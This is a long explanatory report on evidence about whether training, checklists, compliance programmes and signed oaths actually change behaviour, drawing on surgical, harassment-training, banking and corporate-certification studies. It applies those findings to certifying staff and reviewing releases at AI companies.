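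QIC-WD's *Training Transfer*, a research summary by a US workforce centre, reports that support from supervisors, colleagues or the organisation as a whole can help people apply their training at work. Coaching also helps, and so does fear of a supervisor's disapproval, which may partly explain why warning emails copied to managers worked in the phishing experiment. Setting goals after a course showed no significant link with applying the training. Neither did experience, although beginners responded most to the ethics content of the investment adviser exam.

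Researchers disagree on whether support from supervisors or from colleagues does more to help people use their training. Ng reports in *The Influence of Supervisory and Peer Support on the Transfer of Training* that Blume and colleagues found a stronger effect for supervisors. But in Ng's own survey of 48 Malaysian health department employees, only support from colleagues made a significant difference. Such surveys ask the same people how much support they get and how much of their training they use. Blume and colleagues found that this inflates the link between the two, perhaps because people who are happy at work rate both highly.

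Martin (2010), in *Workplace Climate and Peer Support as Determinants of Training Transfer*, avoided that problem by using supervisors' ratings of trainees before and after a course. Trainees in a division with a poor working climate improved as much as those in a good climate if their colleagues supported them, and less if they didn't. This is a reason to train whole teams. If an AI company certifies only one engineer in each team, that engineer's colleagues may not understand an objection they raise well enough to support it.

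### A day of training and a year of coaching at veterans' hospitals

The Veterans Health Administration runs the largest national integrated health care system in the United States. In 2006 it began a national programme to train surgical teams, starting with a few volunteers. From January 2007 the programme was compulsory for hospitals that performed surgery and had an intensive care unit. Neily, Mills and colleagues (2010) describe the training in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*.

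Each hospital spent two months preparing with the trainers. It then closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthesiologists, nurses and technicians could attend the training together. Through lectures, videos and group work, they learned methods that airlines had developed for flight crews. These included recognising warning signs, stepping back to reassess a situation and challenging a colleague who seemed to be creating a risk.

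The hospitals then had to add briefings and debriefings to their working day. Before an operation, the team used a checklist to review the patient and the equipment. Afterwards, it discussed what had gone well and what needed fixing. Hospitals could adapt the sample checklists, and most wrote separate versions for different kinds of surgery. Some printed them on laminated cards, and others used whiteboards with sliders to mark each completed item.

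Over the following year, the trainers held four coaching calls with each hospital, usually speaking to a nurse and a surgeon or chief of surgery. They asked which surgical departments were holding briefings and for how many operations, and helped with problems.

Teams described learning in briefings that a patient was taking blood thinners or still needed a heart check before surgery. Debriefings led staff to repair broken instruments and order spare sets. About two-thirds of the trained hospitals also said the operating room had become more efficient, which probably made the routine easier to keep up.

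Neily and colleagues compared 74 trained hospitals with 34 not yet trained, using a sample of 182,409 operations. They counted deaths from any cause within 30 days of major surgery other than heart surgery. The death rates in this table are adjusted for how ill the patients were.

| | 74 trained hospitals | 34 hospitals not yet trained |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 operations, first year | 17 | 15 |
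| Deaths per 1,000 operations, following year | 14 | 14 |
| Change in observed mortality | −18% | −7% |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | −24% to −9% | −20% to +6% |

A confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. For the trained hospitals, the whole range is below zero. The other hospitals may have improved or got slightly worse.

### How many deaths the training may have prevented

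Deaths per 1,000 operations fell from 17 to 14 at the trained hospitals and from 15 to 14 elsewhere. The programme may not explain the extra drop of two, because the trained hospitals started with a higher rate, and hospitals often do better the year after an unusually bad one whatever they do.

Neily and colleagues therefore compared hospitals that were alike in their earlier death and complication rates, size, complexity and location. Among these, deaths fell about 50% more with training than without it (95% confidence interval: 10% to 107% more). If that ratio applies to the fall of three deaths per 1,000, about two of them would have been avoided anyway:

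3 ÷ 1.5 = 2

3 − 2 = 1

The remaining difference of one death per 1,000 operations is half the first estimate, but in a health system that performs 100,000 such operations a year, it would still mean 100 fewer deaths.

Even this may be too high, because regional directors chose their training dates partly by how ready their hospitals were. Hospitals that are ready for a new programme may be better at improving in general, and matching them on past death rates doesn't remove that difference. Also, the untrained group's figures compare 2006 with 2007, but 32 of the 74 trained hospitals started a year later.

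Two other results suggest that the programme itself had an effect. Each additional quarter in the programme was associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 1.0). The researchers also rated each hospital's use of briefings and debriefings on a four-level scale, from none to all operations, and each step up was associated with 0.6 fewer deaths per 1,000 (0.3 to 0.8). However, the hospitals reported their own use of these, and nobody audited the reports. Well-run hospitals may also hold more briefings and, for other reasons, have fewer deaths.

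*Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity* (Young-Xu, Neily and Mills, 2011), a later analysis of the same programme, found that complications fell too. Results elsewhere are less consistent. The review *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery* describes a study in which deaths fell from 2.7% to 1% within nine months of team training but rose to 1.5% a year later. It also describes a trial that randomly assigned hospitals to receive training or not. Deaths fell in both groups, and the difference between them was so uncertain that training could have prevented many deaths or caused some.

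*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* includes a US study of a checklist introduced with team training, monitoring and coaching, much like the veterans' programme. The death rate was 0.9% in the year before and 1.0% in the year after, although infections after bowel surgery fell by about half. So training and coaching do not guarantee fewer deaths, at least at hospitals where the death rate is already low.

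### Ontario's checklist: 98% compliance and little change

In a 2009 study of the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist, the in-hospital death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after hospitals introduced it. Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly the share of operations in which they used a checklist.

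Hospitals reported using a checklist in 92% of operations from April to June 2010, and in at least 98% after that. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) examined whether patients did better. For each of 101 hospitals, they compared three months of operations before the checklist with three months after it, leaving out the three months on either side of its introduction. The comparison covered 109,341 operations before and 106,370 after.

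| Outcome, with 95% confidence interval | Before the checklist | After the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, all patients | 0.71% (0.66 to 0.76) | 0.65% (0.60 to 0.70) |
| Deaths, inpatients only | 1.71% (1.59 to 1.83) | 1.58% (1.46 to 1.69) |
| Complications, all patients | 3.86% (3.76 to 3.96) | 3.82% (3.71 to 3.92) |

None of these changes was statistically significant. Deaths fell by six per 10,000 operations, and some of that fall might have happened anyway, since surgical results tend to improve over time. No group of patients clearly benefited, including emergency patients and the elderly.

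The study's confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. That rules out anything like the halving of deaths reported in 2009, but it is consistent with a moderate benefit. The 18% fall at the trained veterans' hospitals would just fit within the range, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

Comparing only Ontario's inpatients with the veterans' hospitals is somewhat fairer, because 61% of the Ontario patients had surgery without being admitted and very few of those died. The inpatients' death rate started at about 17 per 1,000 operations, the same as at the trained veterans' hospitals, and fell by 1.3. This drop was closer to the drop of one at the untrained veterans' hospitals than to the drop of three at the trained ones, although the Ontario study covered a much shorter period.

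### Too little time, or too little use?

Urbach and colleagues offer two main explanations. Ontario's hospitals may not have used the checklist properly, or the checklist may do less than it appeared to in earlier studies. Those studies often compared results before and after hospitals adopted the checklist, without a control group. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were watching, and hospitals that saw no improvement were less likely to publish. Apart from the 2009 study, the earlier studies with large effects combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer set of checklists.

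There are good reasons to suspect that hospitals used the checklist poorly. According to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health questioned the hospitals' figures in an editorial published with the study. A coordinator at each hospital, often a nurse, typically decided whether a checklist counted as complete. A hospital could therefore report 98% compliance even if nurses read the items aloud to surgeons who were already washing their hands. The study has no observations from operating rooms, so it can't show how often such box-ticking happened.

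Researchers at a Dutch hospital found that staff fully completed a compulsory checklist for only 39% of operations. The odds of death fell by 77% among patients with a complete checklist but did not fall among the rest. Urbach and colleagues think selection, rather than proper use of the checklist, probably explains much of the gap. A team trying to save a patient who is bleeding heavily may skip the checklist, and that patient is more likely to die with or without it.

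The checklist also had little time to work before Ontario's measurements ended. If deaths fall by 0.5 per 1,000 operations with each quarter of practice, as they did at the veterans' hospitals, most of the benefit would have come later. But Urbach and colleagues got similar results with longer and shorter periods, so the objection about poor use is stronger.

Some of the people who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada rejected the study more broadly. In a reply published by Longwoods, they said its methods and conclusions troubled them and that its publication might harm patients. They knew how hospitals had introduced the checklist, but they also had a stake in its success.

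Berry, Edmondson and colleagues, in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, describe a voluntary twelve-part programme in South Carolina that added more training. They designed it because checklists had produced uneven results across whole populations and because surgical teams have to change their behaviour to use a checklist well. Each hospital formed a leadership group that included executives and clinicians.

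### What the veterans' hospitals did differently

| | Veterans' hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | A full day for the whole team, with operating rooms closed | No formal team training required, though 97 of 101 hospitals used some special programme or education |
| Coaching | Four calls over a year | No province-wide requirement reported |
| Stopping a procedure | Staff learned to challenge colleagues over safety risks | No comparable training required |
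| Measuring use | Hospitals' own reports during coaching calls | Hospitals' own reports, which the ministry published |
| Measuring deaths | A year before and a year after, with a comparison group | Three months before and three months after, with no comparison group |

Neither paper describes a formal right to stop an operation. Nurses at the veterans' hospitals had practised raising concerns in front of surgeons, who attended the same sessions and heard that nurses were expected to speak up. But a surgeon could presumably still go ahead despite a concern. The briefing made it easier for the surgeon to listen, because a delay to find the right implant is much less disruptive before the first incision than after it.

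The veterans' trainers asked about briefings so they could coach the hospital, while Ontario's ministry published compliance percentages that could embarrass a hospital. Hospitals have more reason to exaggerate their compliance to the public than to a coach. An AI company that publishes the share of its projects with a completed risk assessment should expect that figure to rise quickly too, whether or not the assessments improve.

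### Why neither study shows what a course does alone

The trained veterans' hospitals received the course, the compulsory briefings and the coaching together, and no hospital in the study received only the course or only the new routine, so their effects can't be separated. The Ontario results don't isolate the effect of the routine either, because most hospitals there added some education of their own. Comparing the two health systems directly would not settle this, since their patients, checklists and methods of measurement all differed.

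The invented AI company described earlier shows how misleading a package can be. Its staff change three risky decisions a year without certificates and five with them. Now suppose the company introduces a briefing before every major decision. Staff are then present at 80 decisions instead of 40, and they raise every relevant point they know instead of half. The team still heeds half of what they raise.

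| Decisions changed per year | No briefings | Briefings |
|---|---|---|
| Staff without certificates | 3 | 12 |
| Staff with certificates | 5 | 20 |

The certificate alone adds two changed decisions, the briefings alone add nine, and both together add 17. Once the briefings exist, the certificate adds eight decisions instead of two, because staff then have regular opportunities to use what they know. A researcher who compares the company only before and after it introduces both would find the increase of 17 and might credit the certificate. Other numbers would give other results, but only a study that includes all four combinations (neither, each alone, and both) could distinguish between them.

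The veterans' study is therefore weak evidence for an exam like the AIGP, which includes no briefings or coaching and doesn't require a candidate's colleagues to take part. It better supports building training into the steps before a release. For example, the people who collected the data, tested the model and will monitor it could meet before each launch and each say what might go wrong while there is still time to fix it.

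Such a meeting would probably take longer to improve than a surgical briefing. Surgical teams can practise before every operation and usually learn within weeks whether the patient survived. A team that releases two AI models a year has only two chances to practise, and it may never hear from the people its system harmed.

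## Harassment and diversity training in US companies: courses as a legal defence

Harassment training can benefit a US employer even if it prevents no harassment. When an employee sues over harassment by a supervisor, the company can cite its policies and courses in its defence, and courts rarely ask whether those measures work. A company that pays for AI governance certificates may also hope for some protection from blame.

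Researchers have followed hundreds of US workplaces over three decades to see what happened after they introduced harassment or diversity training. The share of women in management tended to rise after companies trained managers to deal with harassment. It mostly did not rise after harassment training for all employees or after diversity training, and for some groups of women it fell.

### What the Supreme Court offered employers in 1998

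Two Supreme Court rulings from 1998, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, settled when a company is liable for sexual harassment by a supervisor. Ryb (2026), in *The Privatization of Sexual Harassment Adjudication and the Eclipse of Civil Rights*, sets out the rule. If the harassment leads to dismissal, demotion or a similar penalty, the company has no defence. Otherwise it can escape liability by proving two things:

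1. It took reasonable care to prevent harassment and to correct it promptly.
2. The employee unreasonably failed to use the protection on offer, such as a complaint procedure.

Ryb, who opposes the defence, reports that most courts accept a written policy as proof of reasonable care and don't insist on training, though training helps the employer's case. In 2012 a federal court in Puerto Rico ruled that evidence of training amply showed that the island's power company had met its duty. In 2009 a New York court remarked that an employer would have had an even stronger case if it had made sure that staff took its supposedly mandatory course. Courts don't require results, and one appeals court wrote in 1999 that an employer "need not prove success in preventing harassing behavior".

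Many employees do not meet the second condition. About 70% of people who experience harassment never mention it to a supervisor, manager or union representative, according to a 2016 report from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law. Courts have also rejected claims from employees who waited two and a half months to complain.

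A 2019 case against Wal-Mart shows that a course may not have to achieve much for the employer to win in court. An employee on the night shift alleged that an assistant manager had harassed her for months. The store manager interviewed only the two of them, found the complaint unsubstantiated, and told the assistant manager to retake the company's anti-harassment training. The assistant manager had already been written up twice and moved to the night shift after another employee complained about him. The appeals court ruled for Wal-Mart, citing its policy, its prompt investigation and the four months the employee had waited before reporting.

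Ryb found at least ten rulings in 2024 in which employers won on this defence without a trial, but nobody keeps a full count.

By 1997, 75% of American companies had mandatory harassment training and 95% had a complaints procedure (Kalev, 2020). Employers had adopted these programmes without knowing that the Supreme Court would count them in their favour a year later.

### How a programme becomes evidence of compliance

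Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and legal scholar, argued that the 1998 rulings were part of a longer process in which employers shaped the law meant to govern them. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues call this legal endogeneity in *When organizations rule* (2011). Dobbin describes how it works in *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, a review of Edelman's book on the subject.

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work in very general terms, so employers had to guess what would count as compliance. Personnel specialists, who often exaggerated the legal risk, persuaded them to adopt complaint procedures, performance reviews and training. Once these were common, company lawyers began citing them in court. Judges first mentioned them in passing, then treated them as relevant, and eventually accepted their existence as evidence that a company had not discriminated. Each ruling gave other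 employers a reason to adopt the same measures. According to Dobbin, the measures persist because of evidence that they help employers in court, not evidence that they prevent discrimination.

Courts have in effect approved decoupling, where an employer's formal measures are separate from its actual practice. An employer that adopts such measures only for show usually runs some risk that an outsider will notice, but here the courts have started checking for the same measures.

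To test the theory, Edelman and colleagues took a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They looked for deference, where a judge treats a policy or programme as a sign of fairness without examining whether it is adequate. In a case from 2000, for example, an employee who accused her immediate supervisor of harassment had not used the company's complaint procedure, which required her to complain to him first. The court acknowledged this and still ruled for the company, on the grounds that "any reasonable policy will do".

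Deference became more common. It appeared in 20% to 30% of lower federal court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. The researchers found none in the appeals courts before 1980, but it appeared in almost 30% of their opinions by the mid-1990s.

Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) used the same sample in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* to study who won. Employees won at least part of their case in 43% of the opinions. An employee with a 43% chance of winning has odds of 0.43 ÷ 0.57, or about 0.75. By the study's estimates, deference to one programme cuts those odds by two-thirds, to 0.25, which is a 20% chance. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

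| What the judge does with one programme or policy | Employee's chance of winning something |
|---|---|
| Does not consider it | 43% |
| Accepts it without examining it | 20% |
| Examines it and finds it adequate | 19% |
| Examines it and finds it inadequate | 98% |

A programme that judges did not examine therefore helped an employer almost as much as one they examined and approved, without the risk of failing the examination. Judges also accepted nearly twice as many programmes without examining them as they approved after examination.

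The figures don't prove that deference decided these cases. A judge may have decided on other grounds and mentioned the programme afterwards to justify the ruling. Krieger and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because the pattern also held between opinions by the same judge and was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It is harder to rule out that employers with proper policies discriminate less, so the employees who sue them have weaker claims on average. Deferring to a policy is a poor way to find out whether an employer discriminated, but a ruling reached that way can still be correct.

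### Diversity training compared with putting somebody in charge

Whether the programmes deserved this credit depends on their effects in the workplace. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) studied data on 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. They asked personnel managers when each diversity programme started, then matched the answers to the annual staff counts by race and sex that employers send to the government. They compared each workplace with itself over time, so fixed differences between workplaces cannot explain the results.

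Diversity training teaches managers about stereotypes, discrimination law and working with different groups. The researchers compared it with three ways of making somebody responsible for progress: a written affirmative action plan with yearly goals, a committee drawn from several departments, and full-time diversity staff. For the average company that adopted each measure, the table shows the share of management jobs each group held when the measure was introduced and the estimated share with it in place.

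| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity training | 19.4% → 19.4% | 1.7% → 1.6% | 2.2% → 2.3% |
| Affirmative action plan | 13.2% → 14.2% | 1.7% → 1.7% | 2.4% → 2.5% |
| Diversity committee | 23.0% → 26.2% | 1.4% → 1.8% | 2.0% → 2.2% |
| Full-time diversity staff | 15.7% → 17.1% | 1.4% → 1.6% | 2.1% → 2.4% |

The small fall for black women after training is statistically significant, but the small rise for black men is not. Committees and dedicated staff helped all three groups. Because black managers started from such a low share, a rise of 0.4 percentage points, from 1.4% to 1.8%, is an increase of almost 30%.

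Kalev and colleagues explain this with the old idea from organisational sociology that people given a new goal on top of their existing work tend to carry on as before. If diversity is everyone's job, nobody has to explain why it hasn't improved, but a committee that meets every month can ask for an explanation.

Training also had a significantly more positive effect for white women in workplaces with at least one of the three responsibility measures. The difference was larger between companies with and without federal contracts. Contractors usually have to make an official responsible for affirmative action. After they introduced training, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by about 11%, and the odds for black men rose by about 9%. At other companies, the odds fell after training by about 9% for white women and 11% for black women. But contractors also face government reviews,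 so fear of a review may explain as much of the difference as having a responsible official does.

These programmes were not assigned at random, so something else may explain the gains. For example, a company that appoints diversity staff may have just hired a chief executive who wants to promote women anyway. The researchers checked for this by looking only at companies that adopted each programme at some point, and by testing whether other changes two or three years earlier could account for the gains. The results held up, which makes other explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out.

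### Which harassment courses helped

Harassment is hard to count because a course that teaches people to recognise it may lead to more complaints. *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2019) therefore used women's representation in management as an indirect measure. Women often leave their jobs after being harassed, so if a programme reduces harassment, more women should become and remain managers. The study covered 805 companies from 1971 to 2002.

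Employers often don't distinguish between harassment training for managers and harassment training for all employees. Manager training typically covers how to spot harassment, step in and handle a complaint, so it treats trainees as people who can help. Training for all employees typically lists forbidden behaviour and its punishments, which treats the men attending as suspects.

| Programme | Women managers increased | Women managers decreased |
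|---|---|---|
| Training for managers | White women, where women held up to about 17% of management jobs; black, Hispanic and Asian-American women, where women held more than 37.5% | No group |
| Training for all employees | No group | White women, where women held more than 37.5% of management jobs |
| Complaint procedure | Hispanic women, where women held more than 37.5% of management jobs | Black and Hispanic women, where women held less than 7%; Asian-American women, where women held up to 37.5% |

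The largest gains from manager training were 14% to 16%. In a workplace where 5% of managers were white women, a 16% increase would raise that share to 5.8%.

Earlier research had led Dobbin and Kalev to expect much of this. In one survey of federal workers, 66% of women who filed a complaint said they had faced retaliation. Surveys also suggest that women are more likely than men to believe a complaint, so complaint procedures should do less harm in companies with more women in charge. Dobbin and Kalev attribute the losses among white women to men who feel threatened once women hold many of the management jobs.

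That explanation is plausible, but the study did not measure whether anyone felt threatened. It also produced 48 estimates (three programmes, four groups of women and four levels of women in management), and two or three would normally reach statistical significance by chance. The general advantage of manager training is more convincing than any single estimate.

In the earlier experiments that Dobbin and Kalev review, employee training improved people's knowledge of company policy and their ability to recognise harassment, but it could worsen their attitudes. Men who had scored high on a scale of likelihood to harass often scored even higher after the course. In another experiment, trained men became more likely to blame the victim.

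The best evidence on behaviour comes from bystander training, which teaches people to intervene when they see a problem. A meta-analysis of field studies on college campuses found that it increased both helping behaviour and the intention to help. Soldiers who had taken such a course were more likely to say four months later that they had stepped in to stop an assault or stalking. This evidence is mostly self-reported, and most of the studies took place outside companies.

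A course for AI staff can take either approach. It could list prohibited uses and the fines for them, which would resemble the employee training, or it could give product managers practice in handling an engineer's objection to a release. The harassment studies support the second approach, as do the results on branch supervisors in finance and on surgeons who trained alongside their nurses.

### The case for rewarding employers anyway

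Workforce composition is a crude measure of a course's effects. Diversity training that stopped managers from insulting their staff but didn't change whom they promoted would count as a failure in these studies. The data also end in 2002, before online courses became widespread, and the management category covers everyone from junior managers to the chief executive.

Federal surveys measured harassment more directly, but their results are no more encouraging. In 1980, when harassment training was almost unknown in the US government, 42% of women working there said they had experienced at least one of six specific forms of harassment in the previous two years. By 1987 three-quarters of federal workers had taken a course, and the figure was still 42%. In 1994 it was 44%. The rate might have risen without the training, but a large benefit would probably have shown up in these figures.

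Without the legal credit, some employers might not train anyone. By 2002, 82% of the companies in the harassment study trained their managers, and that training seems to have helped. Ryb also cites a legal scholar who defends the 1998 rule on different grounds, arguing that employers can't prevent every crude remark and might police ordinary conversation if they were liable for each one.

Courts give a company the same credit whatever the quality of its training. Suppose a basic course costs $50,000 a year and a better one, with coaching for managers, costs $250,000. Either saves the company $300,000 in expected legal costs, and the better course saves another $150,000 because fewer people quit. The company buys the basic course because it comes out $250,000 ahead, compared with $200,000 for the better one. If courts gave credit only for courses that worked, the basic course would lose the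 company $50,000, and the company would buy the better one.

The current rule may also discourage employers from testing whether their training works. If a company tests its course and gets a bad result, an employee who later sues could try to use that result as evidence against it.

A course that mainly keeps discrimination cases out of court could reduce the overall pressure on a company to change, because lawsuits may do more than training to diversify management. Kalev and colleagues found that after a discrimination lawsuit, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by about 15%, and the odds for black women and black men rose by 3% to 5%.

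### Prosecutors who ask whether a programme works

Federal prosecutors apply a different test to companies under criminal investigation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells them to consider "the adequacy and effectiveness" of a company's compliance programme, both when the offence occurred and when they decide whether to bring charges. Their assessment can affect the charges and the terms of any settlement.

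In its guidance, the U.S. Department of Justice expects prosecutors to consider training together with who holds responsibility, how staff report problems, and what the company rewards and punishes. These should show that the programme is "well-integrated into the company's operations and workforce". The Department also expects prosecutors to ask whether the company has evaluated how far its training affects what employees do. Completion rates alone would not show this effect.

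The 2024 update extended this to AI. Law360's *DOJ Adds AI Risk To Corporate Compliance Program* quotes the head of the department's Criminal Division as saying that prosecutors will assess how firms manage the risks of new technology "both in their business and in their compliance programs". Lawyers were still basing their advice to companies on that version in March 2026, for example in *AI and Corporate Compliance* (Blikshteyn, Newman and Issar, 2026).

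These are better questions than the ones courts ask about harassment training, and a prosecutor can demand internal records that an employee's lawyer may struggle to get. But prosecutors usually get involved after something has gone wrong, and a polished programme could impress them as it has impressed judges. Guidance is also easier to withdraw than a Supreme Court ruling is to overturn. In January 2026 the EEOC voted two to one to rescind the harassment guidance it had approved in 2024 (EEOC, 2026), but it noted that the Court's precedents still apply, so the 1998 defence survives.

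### A similar defence in state AI laws

Two US states have written a comparable defence into laws on AI. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, covers systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. A company that breaks the Act can defend itself by showing that it found the violation, for instance through testing or an internal review, fixed it, and otherwise complies with a recognised framework for managing AI risk. The Act names ISO/IEC 42001 and the framework from NIST, the US standards agency. In 2025 the legislature postponed the Act's start while its terms were still in dispute.

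Texas has had a similar provision in force since January 2026. It can protect a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if the company substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework.

Both laws require more than the 1998 rulings do. An employer can use the harassment defence even if it never noticed the harassment, but an AI company must have caught its own mistake, so it has a reason to test its systems and listen to employees who find flaws. Another difference is that the state attorney general brings the AI cases, rather than an individual with one lawyer and little money.

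Edelman's process could start again with the framework requirement. The obvious evidence for a company to produce is an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which doesn't show that the system in dispute was safe. If courts accept the certificate without examining it, companies will buy the cheapest audit that qualifies. To avoid this, a judge could ask for the internal review itself, including who carried it out, what they found, and what the company changed before anyone complained.

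## Signed declarations: oaths, executives' certifications and audited safety systems

A company can also ask someone to sign a declaration about its systems. The declaration may be only a promise, it may make the signer personally liable by law, or an outside auditor may have checked the work first.

Promising to be honest reduced cheating in a large experiment, although many people who promised still cheated. Audited safety certificates tend to go to workplaces that were already safer, and researchers disagree about whether those workplaces then improve further. The effect of legal liability is harder to measure, because the laws that introduced it also changed many other things.

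### Promises with no penalty

*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) tested honesty oaths on 21,506 people in the UK and the US. Participants earned money in an online sorting task, reported their earnings, and paid 35% of the reported amount as a tax that went to the Red Cross. They could underreport without penalty, but the researchers knew what they had earned.

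Some participants took no oath, and the rest took one of 21. The researchers wrote a plain oath and chose the other 20 from 98 suggestions by experts. Results for each wording appear in the preprint, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (2024), including these:

| Oath | People who underreported | Tax lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 21.9% |
| Plain: "I hereby declare that I will provide honest information in this study" | 27.5% | 18.1% |
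| Plain, but naming the exact task: reporting final income from the sorting task | 18.5% | 11.6% |
| Plain, after a statement that misreporting is forbidden | 21.5% | 12.0% |
| Plain, after "I am an honest person" | 27.8% | 17.9% |
| Plain, after "To earn the trust of my fellow citizens" | 28.8% | 21.2% |

Ten of the 21 oaths significantly raised the share of income that people declared, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points compared with no oath. The most effective oaths named the behaviour or explained what counted as dishonest, while appeals to character and trust had little effect.

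The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the 20 elaborate oaths was significantly better than the plain one, and the plain one was not significantly better than no oath. The experts who helped design the study also failed to predict which wordings would work best, so a company's lawyers would probably struggle to choose a good one.

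Even with the best wording, almost one person in five promised to report honestly and then didn't. The honest participants had made the same promise, so nobody could have told the two groups apart by reading it. An oath can therefore improve behaviour without helping outsiders judge any particular signer.

It is unclear how well the result would carry over to a workplace. In Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior*, Shaul Shalvi, a behavioural economist who was not involved in the study, said that researchers still need to test the successful oaths in real settings. Another series of experiments, *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, found a small benefit overall, but in one experiment the oath made people more dishonest. According to its discussion, earlier studies had found little evidence that oaths work in the field.

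Sebastian Hafenbrädl, one of the researchers behind the large test, suggests in IESE Insight's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* that oaths may be most useful where employees report things that are hard to verify. That is sensible, since a company that can easily check a report has less need for a promise. But when reports are hard to check, the company would also struggle to find out whether the oath had worked.

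### What happened when customers mentioned the Dutch bankers' oath

Dutch bank employees have to swear an oath in a ceremony, promising among other things to make the customer's interests central. The requirement began with senior executives in 2013 and covered all bank staff from 2015. *Oath and discipline*, from the Dutch banking association (NVB), explains that banks can hold employees personally accountable for breaking the rules behind the oath. But in 2016 Dutch News' *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* reported research in which two-thirds of the financial staff who had sworn the oath did not feel bound by it.

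For *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, Weitzel and Kirchler (2022) sent 51 professional auditors, posing as customers, to 201 branches of two large Dutch banks. Each said they wanted to borrow €8,000 for a car, although they had €12,000 in savings and no plans for the money. They could have paid for the car and still kept the €3,800 reserve that a Dutch budgeting institute recommends, so the loan would mainly have benefited the bank. The researchers randomly varied how the conversation began:

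| What the customer said first | Advisers who favoured the loan |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the bank's conduct | 31 of 67 (46%) |
| Asked how the bank protects its clients' interests | 24 of 67 (36%) |
| Asked what the bankers' oath is for | 20 of 67 (30%) |

Only the question about the oath made a statistically significant difference. Weitzel and Kirchler conclude that the oath does more than remind advisers of their customers' interests. That may be right, but the results for the two reminders differ by only four advisers. Advisers may also think that someone who asks about the oath is more likely to complain.

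The study tested the effect of reminding advisers about the oath, not of taking it, because all of them were legally required to have taken it. When nobody mentioned the oath, nearly half still favoured the loan. The reminder did not significantly weaken the average recommendation for the loan, but more advisers were neutral (12 of 67, compared with 3 of 67 without a reminder). Dutch policy experts had expected the reminder to reduce loan-first advice by 26 percentage points, but the reduction was only 16.

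Weitzel and Kirchler also cite a 2018 study by Harms that used a similar car-loan scenario to test an ethics course at a Dutch bank. The course had no detectable effect on the advice customers received. This result and the phishing experiments suggest that an AI company might benefit more from a question asked at release, such as "Which patients did we not test this on?", than from an oath that staff swore years earlier.

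### A famous finding about signatures that was wrong

In 2012 five researchers reported that people were more honest if they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, instead of at the bottom. Moving the signature cost almost nothing, and governments around the world spent time putting the idea into practice. The evidence came from 161 people across two laboratory experiments and a field experiment in which 13,488 car insurance customers reported their mileage.

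The same five researchers and two colleagues later tried to build on the result and could not reproduce it. In *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020) describe six studies with 5,794 people, including a close repeat, with 1,235 people, of the first laboratory experiment. Signing first made no detectable difference in any of the six studies.

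They also noticed that before the experiment began, customers in one group of the insurance data had driven an average of 75,035 miles and those in the other 59,693. Random assignment should almost never produce such a gap in groups so large. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, then published evidence that the insurance data were fraudulent, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021.

These failures concern where people sign and do not show that signing has no effect. Zickfeld and colleagues compared two times for taking an oath, both before people reported their income. Participants declared 87.4% of their income when they took the oath immediately before reporting it and 85.0% when they took it before the sorting task. That difference is small, so a company has little reason to expect that moving a signature box will make its AI safer.

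### Executives who are personally liable

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report, that to their knowledge it contains no important falsehood, and that it fairly presents the company's finances. They also take responsibility for internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and fraud, and state that they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses. An executive who knowingly certifies a report that breaks the rules faces up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if the violation is wilful.

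No chief executive can personally check every transaction. Many companies therefore ask lower managers to sign statements about their own departments first, a practice called sub-certification. It shows the executive whom to question, but small risks of error add up. Suppose 20 managers each sign a statement that has a 98% chance of being correct, and that their errors are independent. The chance that all 20 are correct is:

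0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

An executive who relies on other people's signatures has a one-in-three chance of signing something false in good faith. Those signatures could even protect the executive, because the criminal penalties apply only to executives who knew the report was wrong. The Act limits this protection by making executives responsible for having controls that bring important information to them.

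The effect of the signature itself is hard to isolate in US companies' accounts. The same Act also created a new regulator for auditors and required companies to assess their internal controls every year, so any improvement after 2002 could have come from those changes. The surgical programme at the veterans' hospitals has the same problem, because it introduced training, briefings and coaching together.

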